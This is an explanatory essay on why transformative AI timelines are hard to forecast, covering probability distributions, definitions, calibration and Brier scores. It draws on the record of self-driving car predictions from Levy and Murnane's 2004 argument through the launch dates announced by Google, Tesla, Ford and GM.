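# Why transformative AI timelines are hard to forecast, and what the record of self-driving car predictions shows

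## What a timeline forecast says and how its calibration is tested

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Governments, companies and researchers plan around them, but forecasters disagree by years and often by decades. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his March 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, gives even odds that AI will have transformed the world by 2038. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the widely read scenario AI 2027, gives even odds that AI will match top human experts at virtually every mental task by 2030. These two summaries illustrate most of the difficulties with such forecasts. Each gives a single year, although the forecaster has a range of years in mind. They also describe different events, and readers can't tell from them whose odds to trust. Older forecasts about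 self-driving cars raise the same difficulties.

### One curve, several dates

A full timeline forecast gives a probability that transformative AI will arrive by each date, such as by the end of 2027 or by 2030, and leaves some probability for the far future and for never. Most people hear only a single year, though more than one year could be chosen to summarize the same forecast.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast had 2028 as its most likely single year and 2030 as its median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The chance did not reach 90% until sometime after 2050. The dates are spread out because the event cannot happen in the past but can happen very late, so the curve rises steeply, peaks, and then declines slowly through decades that are each unlikely but together add up to a substantial probability. The cumulative probability at the 2028 peak was only 27%, so Kokotajlo expected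 his most likely year to pass without the event.

Ord divides the same curve by American presidential term, with 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median can make an unchanged forecast look delayed. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's group complained in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that The Guardian, The Independent and other newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. The same comparison would make the forecast above appear to slip from 2028 to 2030.

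### The event has to be the same event

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. A longer definition offered three ways to qualify:

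- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing the technology behind such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages in 2016.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drove the transition.

Karnofsky called even this version far from precise. Ord's 2038 date refers to an even looser milestone, AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

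Related terms add to the problem. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means AI that can do most or all of the mental work a person can. In February 2026 *Nature* published an argument that the best existing systems already qualified. Ord would set a higher standard but concedes that the point is debatable. Surveys of AI researchers use the terms "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour", meaning the point at which machines could carry out every occupation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the median answers in one 2023 survey were 69 years apart, 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, although the two terms sound nearly the same to most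 people. Changing the wording of the question can move answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

A forecaster can avoid much of this by writing resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened, but this is harder than it sounds. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts that could be marked right or wrong. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, and anyone with the statistics can check it. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether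 "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts with clear criteria and stated probabilities are well calibrated if the events happen about as often as the probabilities imply. For example, about 30% of the events given a 30% probability should occur. Testing this requires a set of forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't, and that result can't show whether the forecaster's 30% probabilities are well calibrated.

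The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between its probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the score for a batch is the average of its forecasts' scores. If three of ten forecasts at 30% come true, those three each score (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 and the other seven each score 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 2.10, so the average is 0.21.

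| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Number that should come true | Brier score if that many do | Brier score if five do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Both groups in the last column score worse. Half the events happened, so 30% was too low and 80% was too high. Both count as overconfidence because each probability was further from 50% than the results justified.

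The two rows also show that the Brier score measures more than calibration. Both groups are perfectly calibrated in the fourth column, but the 80% group scores better because its forecasts are closer to certainty. A forecaster can exploit this by picking easy questions, such as Muehlhauser's example of predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Perfect calibration is even easier to achieve with a coin, by forecasting a 50% chance of heads on many flips. You therefore learn little by comparing the scores of two people who answered different questions. A forecaster of sport or weather, who has plenty of data, may score better than a forecaster of new technology without being more skilled.

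Luck can also affect the results when there are only a few forecasts. If the ten events at 30% are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see exactly three of them happen only about 27% of the time. Seeing one or five happen would not be alarming. Seeing none should happen about 3% of the time, so that result would be a reasonable cause to suspect poor calibration. Technology forecasts are seldom independent, though. One stubborn engineering problem could make bets on robotaxis (cars with no driver that the public can hail) fail in ten different cities, so ten such forecasts provide less information about calibration than ten independent ones.

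### What one missed date is worth

Suppose 2028 ends and AI still falls short of the top human experts. Kokotajlo gave that outcome a probability of about 73%, so his squared error would be 0.27², or about 0.07, which is a good score even though headlines would probably call him wrong. The outcome would be mild evidence in his favour as a forecaster. It would be strong evidence against someone who had put 95% on arrival by then, whose score would be 0.90, close to the worst possible.

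In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a probability of at least 10% within twenty years. If it hasn't arrived by May 2036, that alone won't show the forecast was wrong, because events with a 10% probability usually don't happen. This defence is legitimate, but it becomes less convincing each time a forecaster uses it. Someone who uses it to defend ten separate failed forecasts at 80% has a calibration problem.

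Testing a forecast's calibration requires a stated probability. Muehlhauser observes that having half of one's predictions come true is an excellent record for someone who was 50% confident in them and a dreadful one for someone who was 90% confident. Words like "possibly" and "likely" are not precise enough, since people use them for very different degrees of confidence. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The second phrase implies a high probability. The first could mean 10% or 45%, so no outcome in those years could show it to be badly calibrated.

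A forecast that gives only a date can still be tested more crudely, by checking whether the predicted technology arrived and, if it came late, by how many years. This is the only test available for much of the record of self-driving car predictions.

### What "Level 4" tells you, and what it leaves out

Forecasts about self-driving cars also have a definition problem, which engineers have at least tried to solve. *J3016* (2021), from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the driver and the system divide the driving tasks.

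| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Not applicable |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Stated conditions |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Stated conditions |
| 3 | Drives | Takes over when the system asks or fails | Stated conditions |
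| 4 | Drives, and makes the car safe if something fails | Rides as a passenger | Stated places and conditions |
| 5 | Drives, and makes the car safe if something fails | Rides as a passenger | Wherever a person could drive |

The most important distinction for robotaxis is between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system relies on a human as backup, while a Level 4 system must handle failures itself, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder and calling for help. A car that stops at unexpected roadworks is still Level 4 if a remote worker suggests a way round, but it is Level 3 if it depends on that worker to take over the driving when the system fails.

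However, a level alone is a poor thing to forecast. Manufacturers assign levels according to what they designed the system to do, and no external test exists to confirm them. A prototype with an engineer ready to take the wheel counts as Level 4 if its maker intends it to drive without one. The level also doesn't specify how large or difficult the "stated places" are. Airport shuttles running on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, so a forecast of "Level 4 vehicles by 2020" was in a sense already true when it was made. The wording of the levels has also changed. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer boundary between Levels 3 and 4 as the main change that year, so earlier predictions relied on the less clear version.

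The term "self-driving" is even more ambiguous. SAE advises against it because people use it for a car with no driver in it, a car whose occupants are not driving, and a car that handles any part of the driving.

### Prototype, service, adoption

"Self-driving cars will be here by 2020" can refer to at least three events, which may be many years apart. A working prototype exists once a car completes real trips without anyone driving it, perhaps on a route its builders chose and with an engineer on board. A service exists once the public can hail rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Wide adoption means that such cars make a sizeable share of all journeys, which depends on factories, permits, prices and the patience of city governments as much as on software. Two people could make the same prediction, one meaning a prototype and the other wide adoption, and the first would be right while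 the second was badly wrong.

Sarma and colleagues divide AI forecasts in much the same way, by whether they predict when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it enters widely used products, or when its effects on the economy or security become measurable. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be correct. The time between these stages has varied historically. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, though signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a factory.

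In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), the common errors Ord describes include using the same words to forecast very different things, and forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will". A prototype shows that a car could drive itself through a city, but forecasting a self-driving service means claiming that cars will do so.

Self-driving cars are worth studying because people made many dated predictions about them, some hopeful and some dismissive, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. Transformative AI has no such record because it has not yet arrived.

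## The 2004 judgement that computers could not drive in traffic

The best-known prediction to underrate self-driving cars had no date or probability. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tried to explain which work computers would take over and which they would leave to people. They used driving in traffic as an example of a task that was very hard to program. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads without human help. Writers on automation have cited the mistake ever since, but they often say Levy and Murnane made a stronger claim than they did.

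### What Levy and Murnane claimed

Levy and Murnane's example was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver faces a "wall of images and sounds", as the blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes from their book. He or she has to judge the size and position of oncoming cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, trees and a traffic policeman, and the danger each poses. A programmer could start with a video camera and other sensors. But the turn involves so many factors, they wrote, that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does.

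The longer extract in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012) shows that they hedged the conclusion in three places. They wrote that putting a driver's knowledge into software was enormously difficult "at present" and for "all but highly structured situations", and that computers could not "easily" replace people in such jobs. They also wrote in their opening chapter that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do.

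Later authors dropped the hedges. In *Race Against the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) reported the claim as an assertion that driving in traffic "is not automatable". In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) reported it as a claim that driving was "insusceptible to automation". Aeppel (2015) wrote in the Wall Street Journal, in *What Clever Robots Mean for Jobs*, that the book had declared driverless cars "impossible". Levy told Aeppel that he wasn't happy to be singled out.

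These readings had some basis. Levy and Murnane expected the pattern of work they described to last for some time, and they gave advice on schooling and training that depended on it. But the passage itself was true of 2004, and nobody can score it as a forecast, because "at present" sets no date by which it could fail. In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee summarized the conclusion as driving remaining a human task "for the foreseeable future", a claim that is at least roughly checkable and was wrong.

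### The argument from rules

Levy and Murnane had published the reasoning a year earlier with the economist David Autor. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why, between 1960 and 1998, American employers had come to need fewer people for repetitive work and more for solving problems. They compared computers to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards. A computer is vastly faster, but it too carries out stored instructions that specify what to do in each situation. Applied to driving, the argument has four steps:

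1. A computer can do a task only if a programmer can write down the rules for doing it.
2. People do many things well without being able to state the rules they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up as "We can know more than we can tell", and a driver's skill was one of his examples.
3. Driving through city traffic depends on seeing and moving, and nobody could describe those abilities as programmable rules.
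4. Computers therefore can't drive through city traffic.

The left turn shows how strong the third step was. A programmer might begin with a rule to turn when the nearest oncoming car is at least six seconds away. The program needs more rules for a car that signals but doesn't slow down, a van that may be hiding a motorcycle, and a policeman who waves the driver on against a red light. It also has to find the motorcycle among millions of numbers recording the brightness of points in an image, and people can't explain how they instantly recognize one.

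Autor and colleagues put three qualifications in footnotes, and all three later mattered for driving. First, machines can often do a task that seems to require flexibility if people control the surroundings well enough. Second, a computer does not have to copy everything a person does. Cash machines, for example, replaced much of a bank teller's work without checking signatures or making conversation. Third, pattern-recognition software such as neural networks was under development but had played little part in the decades they were studying.

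### From the desert to public roads

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a race for driverless vehicles in 2003. The engineer Chris Urmson told Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010) that the consensus among roboticists at the time was that it was "too hard". The first race seemed to prove them right. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, the best vehicle failed within eight miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a course of similar length.

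| Year | Event | Result | What made it easier than a driver's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | DARPA race, Mojave Desert | Best vehicle covered under 8 of 142 miles | No city traffic |
| 2005 | DARPA race, Nevada desert | Five vehicles finished 132 miles | No city traffic |
| 2007 | DARPA Urban Challenge | Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won a race of over 50 miles among human-driven and robotic vehicles | A course set aside for the race |
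| 2010 | Google's announcement | Over 1,000 miles with no human intervention, over 140,000 with slight help | Maps made in advance, and a trained person at the wheel |

Google built its team largely from people who had worked on those races, including Urmson. The team had about 15 members and eight cars (seven Toyota Priuses and an Audi). The Los Angeles Times reported in *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010) that the cars had driven on San Francisco's steep, twisting Lombard Street and on Hollywood Boulevard. They were prototypes rather than a service, but they drove in ordinary traffic.

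*Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes a New Yorker article in which Burkhard Bilger described how Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, chose ten 100-mile routes around the Bay Area and beyond. A trip didn't count if the person in the driving seat took the wheel or touched the brakes even once, and the team needed a year and a half to complete all ten. These trips add up to 1,000 miles, so they probably account for much of the 1,000 miles that were announced. If so, the announced figure leaves out the failed attempts, and it measures what the cars could do at their best rather than how often they needed help.

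So the date when the 2003 argument failed depends on what counts as driving. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, wrote that a type of driverless car appeared two years after Autor and colleagues had ruled it out, which would be 2005. The 2010 cars are a much better counterexample, because the 2005 cars were crossing a desert and Autor and colleagues had written about city traffic. Susskind conceded in a footnote that these early cars had a low level of autonomy, and thanked Levy for the point.

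### Which step failed

The argument's weak step was its first, which assumed that a programmer has to write down the rules. Engineers can instead give a program many examples, such as images labelled "motorcycle" or "no motorcycle", and have it adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The finished program still follows rules of a kind, but nobody has to know them beforehand.

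Economists disagree about what such a program has learned. In papers from 2014 and 2015 that Susskind quotes, Autor argued that machines infer the unspoken rules people already follow. If so, the original theory needs only a small change, because driving always followed rules and computers have helped to uncover them. Susskind replied that the machine's rules often look nothing like ours. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself for three days, with no human moves to imitate. Susskind's argument is stronger for Go. For driving, it matters less who is right, because the first step fails either way.

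Learning accounts for only part of what Google showed in 2010, though. The cars also relied on map data that people had collected by driving the roads beforehand, according to The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010). Lasers and radar measured the positions of nearby objects, and the software took the rules of the road into account. A street mapped in detail is closer to the "highly structured situations" that Levy and Murnane had exempted. Google partly overcame the difficulty they described and partly reduced it by mapping the roads first. Learning from data became more important as engineers tried to handle streets and events that maps could not cover.

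### Forecasting from the limits of current methods

The 2003 argument was sound for hand-written rules. It supports a forecast only if we also assume that hand-written rules will remain the only serious method, and an economist's account of what computers did between 1960 and 1998 gives little reason to believe that.

The forecast depends heavily on this assumption, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 2004 a forecaster gave hand-written rules a 2% chance of producing a car that could drive in traffic within twenty years. The forecaster also saw a 50% chance that a different method would mature in that time, and a 60% chance that it would be good enough if it did. The overall probability is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 31%, compared with 2% for a forecaster who considered only hand-written rules. Almost all of the 31% comes from the possibility of a new method, to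 which the argument about hand-written rules does not apply.

Autor and colleagues listed reading the handwriting on a personal cheque, alongside driving, as a task beyond programmable rules, but neural networks were by then reading millions of cheques a day for American banks. Forecasters couldn't have known from this that the same approach would work for traffic, where mistakes kill people, but they had good reason not to treat the limit as permanent.

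Susskind lists several similar failures. For example, Autor wrote in 2015 that computers could not readily identify a bird species from a fleeting glimpse, and an app that did so came out later that year. The list is suggestive, but Susskind chose cases in which economists had underestimated machines and did not count those in which they had been right, so it doesn't show how often arguments of this kind fail.

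### What they had partly right

Driving in traffic was about as hard as Levy and Murnane said. Robohub's *Google's self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) reported that Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, thought deployment was more than eight years away. His forecast was good. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, ten years after Google's announcement and sixteen after the book. A month later, Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) still treated driverless vehicles that could operate across wide areas as hypothetical, writing that they "would" change transport. The left turn also stayed difficult. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* describes how Waymo's cars train for turns across traffic without a green arrow.

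People who corrected the pessimism of 2004 were often too optimistic. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2012 that the challenge of driving on populated roads "has largely been met", although every Google car still had a person ready to take over. Around the time of Bilger's article, Thrun said that letting the cars drive alone was too risky.

In 2015 Levy stood by a more modest claim, that automation would reach tasks such as driving later than many people predicted, and that has held up well. Aeppel also found experts that year who were wrong in opposite directions. The MIT roboticist John Leonard, then 49, had filmed his commute to collect events that would confuse a computer, such as a left turn, and said that driverless cars would not manage busy city streets in his lifetime. Within nine years Waymo was carrying paying passengers through San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Henrik Christensen,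 who headed the robotics programme at Georgia Tech, expected most truck drivers to lose their jobs within ten years, but in 2025 people still drove nearly all the trucks.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out what is now called Moravec's paradox, that computers could match adults at board games and intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a small child at seeing and moving about. The usual explanation is that animals have been under evolutionary pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, so the human brain has elaborate machinery for both and runs it without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it tiring. How hard a task feels therefore reflects only conscious effort, which leaves out most of the work the brain is doing.

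Levy and Murnane describe how this misled a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. In 1964 the committee warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. Because a computer could already play a good game of chess, it was easy to assume that one would soon be able to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl of fruit, as a four-year-old can, but nobody had solved that problem forty years later.

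Levy and Murnane avoided that mistake. They knew that a task that feels easy, such as a left turn, could be very hard to program. But their test also relied on a fact about human minds, which was whether people can explain what they are doing. That matters a great deal when a programmer has to write the rules, but much less when a machine can learn from examples. With the newer method, a task may be automated early because examples are plentiful and errors do little harm, even if people can't explain how they do it. Recognizing a bird in a photograph meets both conditions. An unprotected left turn meets them less well, since dangerous situations are rare in the data and a single error can be fatal.

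Susskind proposes asking instead whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that someone could compose a routine for a machine to perform it, whether or not people work that way. This avoids the mistake of assuming that a machine must do a task the way people do. But it gives forecasters little help with dates, because Susskind also says that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time, and often the only convincing proof that a task is routinisable is a machine that already does it.

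## The launch dates that companies announced between 2012 and 2020

By 2010 Google had cars that could drive in traffic, though not reliably, and over the next ten years company leaders said when the public would get them. Most of their dates fell between 2017 and 2021, so anyone can now check them. The table lists ten of the best-known statements, some of them firm commitments and others closer to hopes.

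| Who and when | What they said | At the due date | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | "Ordinary people" would experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017: some Phoenix residents got free rides with an employee at the wheel | Waymo, Google's former project, operates in 15 large American cities |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His team aimed to spare his 11-year-old son from needing a driving licence in four and a half years | Late 2019: no driverless service was open to the general public | Robotaxis can stand in for a licence only in some cities |
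| Baidu, December 2015 | Self-driving vehicles on the road in three years, mass production in five | 2018: small driverless shuttles ran on enclosed sites | Baidu began selling driverless robotaxi rides in August 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, January 2016 | Owners could summon a car from across the country within two years | 2018: no such feature | Still no such feature |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals would work in a ride service in 2021 | 2021: rides in Miami, with safety drivers | Ford gave up the project in 2022 |
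| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021: people drove nearly all of them | People still drive most of them |
| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without a human touch, even for charging | 2017: no such trip | Such a trip has apparently happened, but people did the charging |
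| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless fleets would work commercially in dense cities in 2019 | 2019: GM postponed the launch | GM's service opened in 2022, and GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
| Waymo, May 2018 | It would buy up to 62,000 minivans, with deliveries from late 2018 | No final date; the whole fleet was about 600 vehicles in 2020 | Waymo has retired the minivans |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | 2020: none | Nearly 2,000 have permission to operate in Texas, and others run in Florida |

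Google's project opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, GM in February 2022 and Baidu in August 2022. Measured from the end of the launch period each had announced, they were 37, 26 and 44 months late, or about three years on average. This average understates the industry's delays because it leaves out companies that gave up or have yet to deliver. It also counts GM's service as a full launch, although it began only at night and in part of San Francisco. GM's cars came off the road in October 2023, after one dragged an injured pedestrian.

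Ford's statement is the easiest to check because it specified a level of automation, a type of business and a year. Waymo's agreement to buy "up to" 62,000 minivans is the hardest to check, since buying only 600 would fulfill it.

### Three versions of one remark

Brin's forecast shows how much a prediction can change in the reporting. He made it on 25 September 2012 at Google's headquarters, where California's governor was signing a bill to allow self-driving cars on the state's roads. According to eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*, Brin said that you could "count on one hand" the years before ordinary people could experience the technology. The headline is much stronger than the quotation. A few weeks later, Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012) reported that Brin predicted robot cars for everyone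 within five years. The Associated Press report of the ceremony, Chea (2012), *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, gave a different date, with autonomous vehicles commercially available within a decade.

These versions differ widely in accuracy. Some ordinary people in Phoenix experienced the technology in 2017 with an employee at the wheel, and three years later they could hail a car with no employee at the wheel. The ten-year version came true for rides, which Waymo was selling in Phoenix well before September 2022, but nobody could yet buy a driverless car. The least accurate version, robot cars for everyone, was a reporter's paraphrase, and that outcome is still a long way off.

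He could also be cautious. In 2014, he talked about self-driving cars replacing private ownership and freeing the land that cities use for parking, but added that this was "all pretty speculative" and that Google was still working on the basics (24/7 Wall St., *Google Chief Sees End to Individual Car Ownership*, 2014).

Urmson's remark about his son changed in a similar way when it was reported. In a March 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson, who ran Google's project, said that his eldest son was 11 and due to take his driving test in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". MyJoyOnline presented this as a plan to make the technology standard on roads within five years.

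A team can commit to a goal it has one chance in five of reaching, so the talk alone is weak evidence of what Urmson expected. But *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think* (Levin, 2015) describes a press event that autumn at which someone asked him when people would be able to buy such a car. He indicated about four years and mentioned his son again, this time calling it "my goal". Because he gave the goal in answer to a question about timing, it is fair to hold him to it, at least loosely. His son turned 16 in 2019, and the first sales to private buyers of a car with no steering wheel were still only planned for December 2026.

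### Musk's moving date

Musk gave more dates than anyone else, for much the same event. The next table lists his forecasts of full autonomy from 2015 to 2019 and shows how late each one was, counting to January 2026, when Tesla first carried members of the public in Austin, Texas, with no employee in the car.

| When he spoke | What he expected | Due | Promised wait (months) | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
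| October 2015 | A car capable of "full autonomy" in about three years | October 2018 | 36 | 87 |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | December 2017 | 24 | 97 |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy in under two years, then at least a year for regulators | June 2018 | 24 | 91 |
| April 2017 | Drivers able to sleep at the wheel in about two years | April 2019 | 24 | 81 |
| March 2018 | Self-driving in "all modes of driving" by the end of next year | December 2019 | 21 | 73 |
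| November 2018 | Full self-driving next year | December 2019 | 13 | 73 |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis next year | December 2020 | 20 | 61 |
| **Average** | | | **23** | **80** |

The average slip is 6.7 years. Musk told people the wait would be about two years, but it was more than eight and a half, roughly four and a half times as long.

Even this is generous to Musk, because only a few cars in one city were running in January 2026, and he had mostly been talking about cars that customers owned and could use anywhere. No privately owned Tesla can yet do that without a driver watching the road. Measured against that promise, the average delay had reached about seven and a half years by December 2026 and was still growing. Part of the reason is that he had promised something close to Level 5, while Ford and GM needed only Level 4.

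The table leaves out two statements about features because they are harder to judge as right or wrong. In February 2019 Musk said that Tesla's software would be "feature complete" that year, meaning a car could find its owner in a car park and complete the trip without the owner stepping in. He said he was certain, adding, "That is not a question mark." In July 2020 he said he was confident that Tesla would finish the "basic functionality" for Level 5 by December. Even if Tesla had met these targets, its customers would have had to keep watching the road, because a car that can attempt every part of a journey may still make a serious mistake once a week.

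Musk kept postponing the date. In January 2021 he was "highly confident" that the car would drive more reliably than a person that year. He made a similar prediction in 2022 and two more in 2023. Over the 91 months from December 2015 to July 2023, his predicted date moved back 72 months, from the end of 2017 to the end of 2023, or about nine and a half months for every year that passed.

Musk's forecasts shortened from three years in October 2015 to five months in July 2023, although someone who learns from missed dates would usually allow more time. A shorter forecast can be reasonable when the product has improved, as Tesla's had, but it is much less reasonable after several years of wrongly predicting "this year". By July 2023 he at least acknowledged his record: "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

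His best forecast of full autonomy was one of his earliest. In October 2014 he thought that people would be able to fall asleep in the car and wake up at their destination by about 2023, which was off by roughly two years on the generous measure. Adding it to the seven forecasts in the table would lower the average slip to about six years. His record is also better over weeks and months. He gave 22 June 2025 as the tentative date for opening the Austin service, and it opened that day. He said a car would deliver itself from the factory to a customer by 28 June, and one did. He also expected production of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, to start in April 2026, and it did, though very slowly. Tesla largely controlled these events and had nearly finished preparing for them, so his accuracy on them is little guide to forecasts that depend on solving a problem nobody has solved.

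### What Tesla offers without a driver

The service that Tesla opened in June 2025 was smaller than the one Musk had described. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that it began with 10 to 12 vehicles. Musk had promised "unsupervised" paid rides in January, but an employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car and could stop it. Tesla started removing these employees from some cars in January 2026. In August, Bonk (2026) reported only that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

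Tesla expanded faster after that. It now runs cars without a supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. The areas covered range from 24 square miles around Tampa to 690 around Austin. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Tesla in the service still has a safety driver.

The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, joined the Austin fleet on 3 September. Tesla then had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). By 4 December the state's register listed 1,958, including 1,224 Cybercabs. Registration permits a car to operate, so fewer may be carrying passengers on a given day. Kothari cites an independent tracker's estimate of a little over 1,300 cars in the working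 fleet.

Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Waymo's had driven more than 200 million by August. Kothari notes that Tesla did not say whether its total includes miles with an employee on board. It probably does, because Tesla's count of unsupervised miles in October was about 3.3 million. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* had quoted a reader who expected Tesla to boast of 10 million miles without mentioning that most of them had a human driver.

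This is a real driverless service, and it grew quickly in the second half of 2026. It is still far smaller than Musk's recent forecasts implied:

- In July 2025 he thought Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the American population by the end of that year. When the year ended, it served Austin and the Bay Area, with an employee in every car.
- In April 2025 he predicted millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026. In another forecast that year, reported by InsideEVs, he expected hundreds of thousands by the end of 2026. The lower figure is still about a hundred times the number registered in Texas.
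- In January 2026 he expected to be in "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year. With less than four weeks left, Tesla was in eight without a driver.

Musk's plan for customers to earn money from their own cars has also been delayed. Axios' *Tesla says it will roll out robotaxis in U.S. next year* (2019) reports that he told investors in April 2019 that Tesla's robotaxi fleets would consist of cars lent by their owners. He also said that every Tesla then in production had "everything necessary for full self driving" except better software. In January 2025 he conceded that cars with the computer Tesla was installing in April 2019 would need a new one. The same month, Fortune (2025) quoted him saying that owners could "probably" add their cars to the fleet in 2026. That July he was sure they could do so in 2026, according to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding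 vehicles it doesn't directly own*. In October 2026 Tesla moved the date to 2027.

People may be able to buy a driverless car before they can rent one out. Tesla opened invitation-only orders for the Cybercab in November 2026 at $29,990. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that Tesla would sell "a few" that month and many more in 2027. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Tesla's staff currently move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and that the software that would let an owner do so isn't finished. Musk also hoped that China would approve Tesla's supervised driving software in December. 刘's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026), in China's National Business Daily, notes that in January he had expected approval there in February.

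### Why public dates are poor evidence of private beliefs

Almost none of these announcements came with a probability, so nobody can test their calibration or conclude from the dates that informed people at the time were wildly overconfident. Ford's announcement would have read the same whether its managers put the chance of a 2021 launch at 30% or at 95%.

The speakers also had reasons to name an early date whatever they believed, some of which are clear from where they spoke. Brin was at the signing of a bill that Google had lobbied for. GM was presenting to investors. Google repeated the story of Urmson's son in *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), on its blog for students, where it would reach young engineers the project wanted to hire. Few of them would have been drawn to a project that expected its first paying passengers to be many years away.

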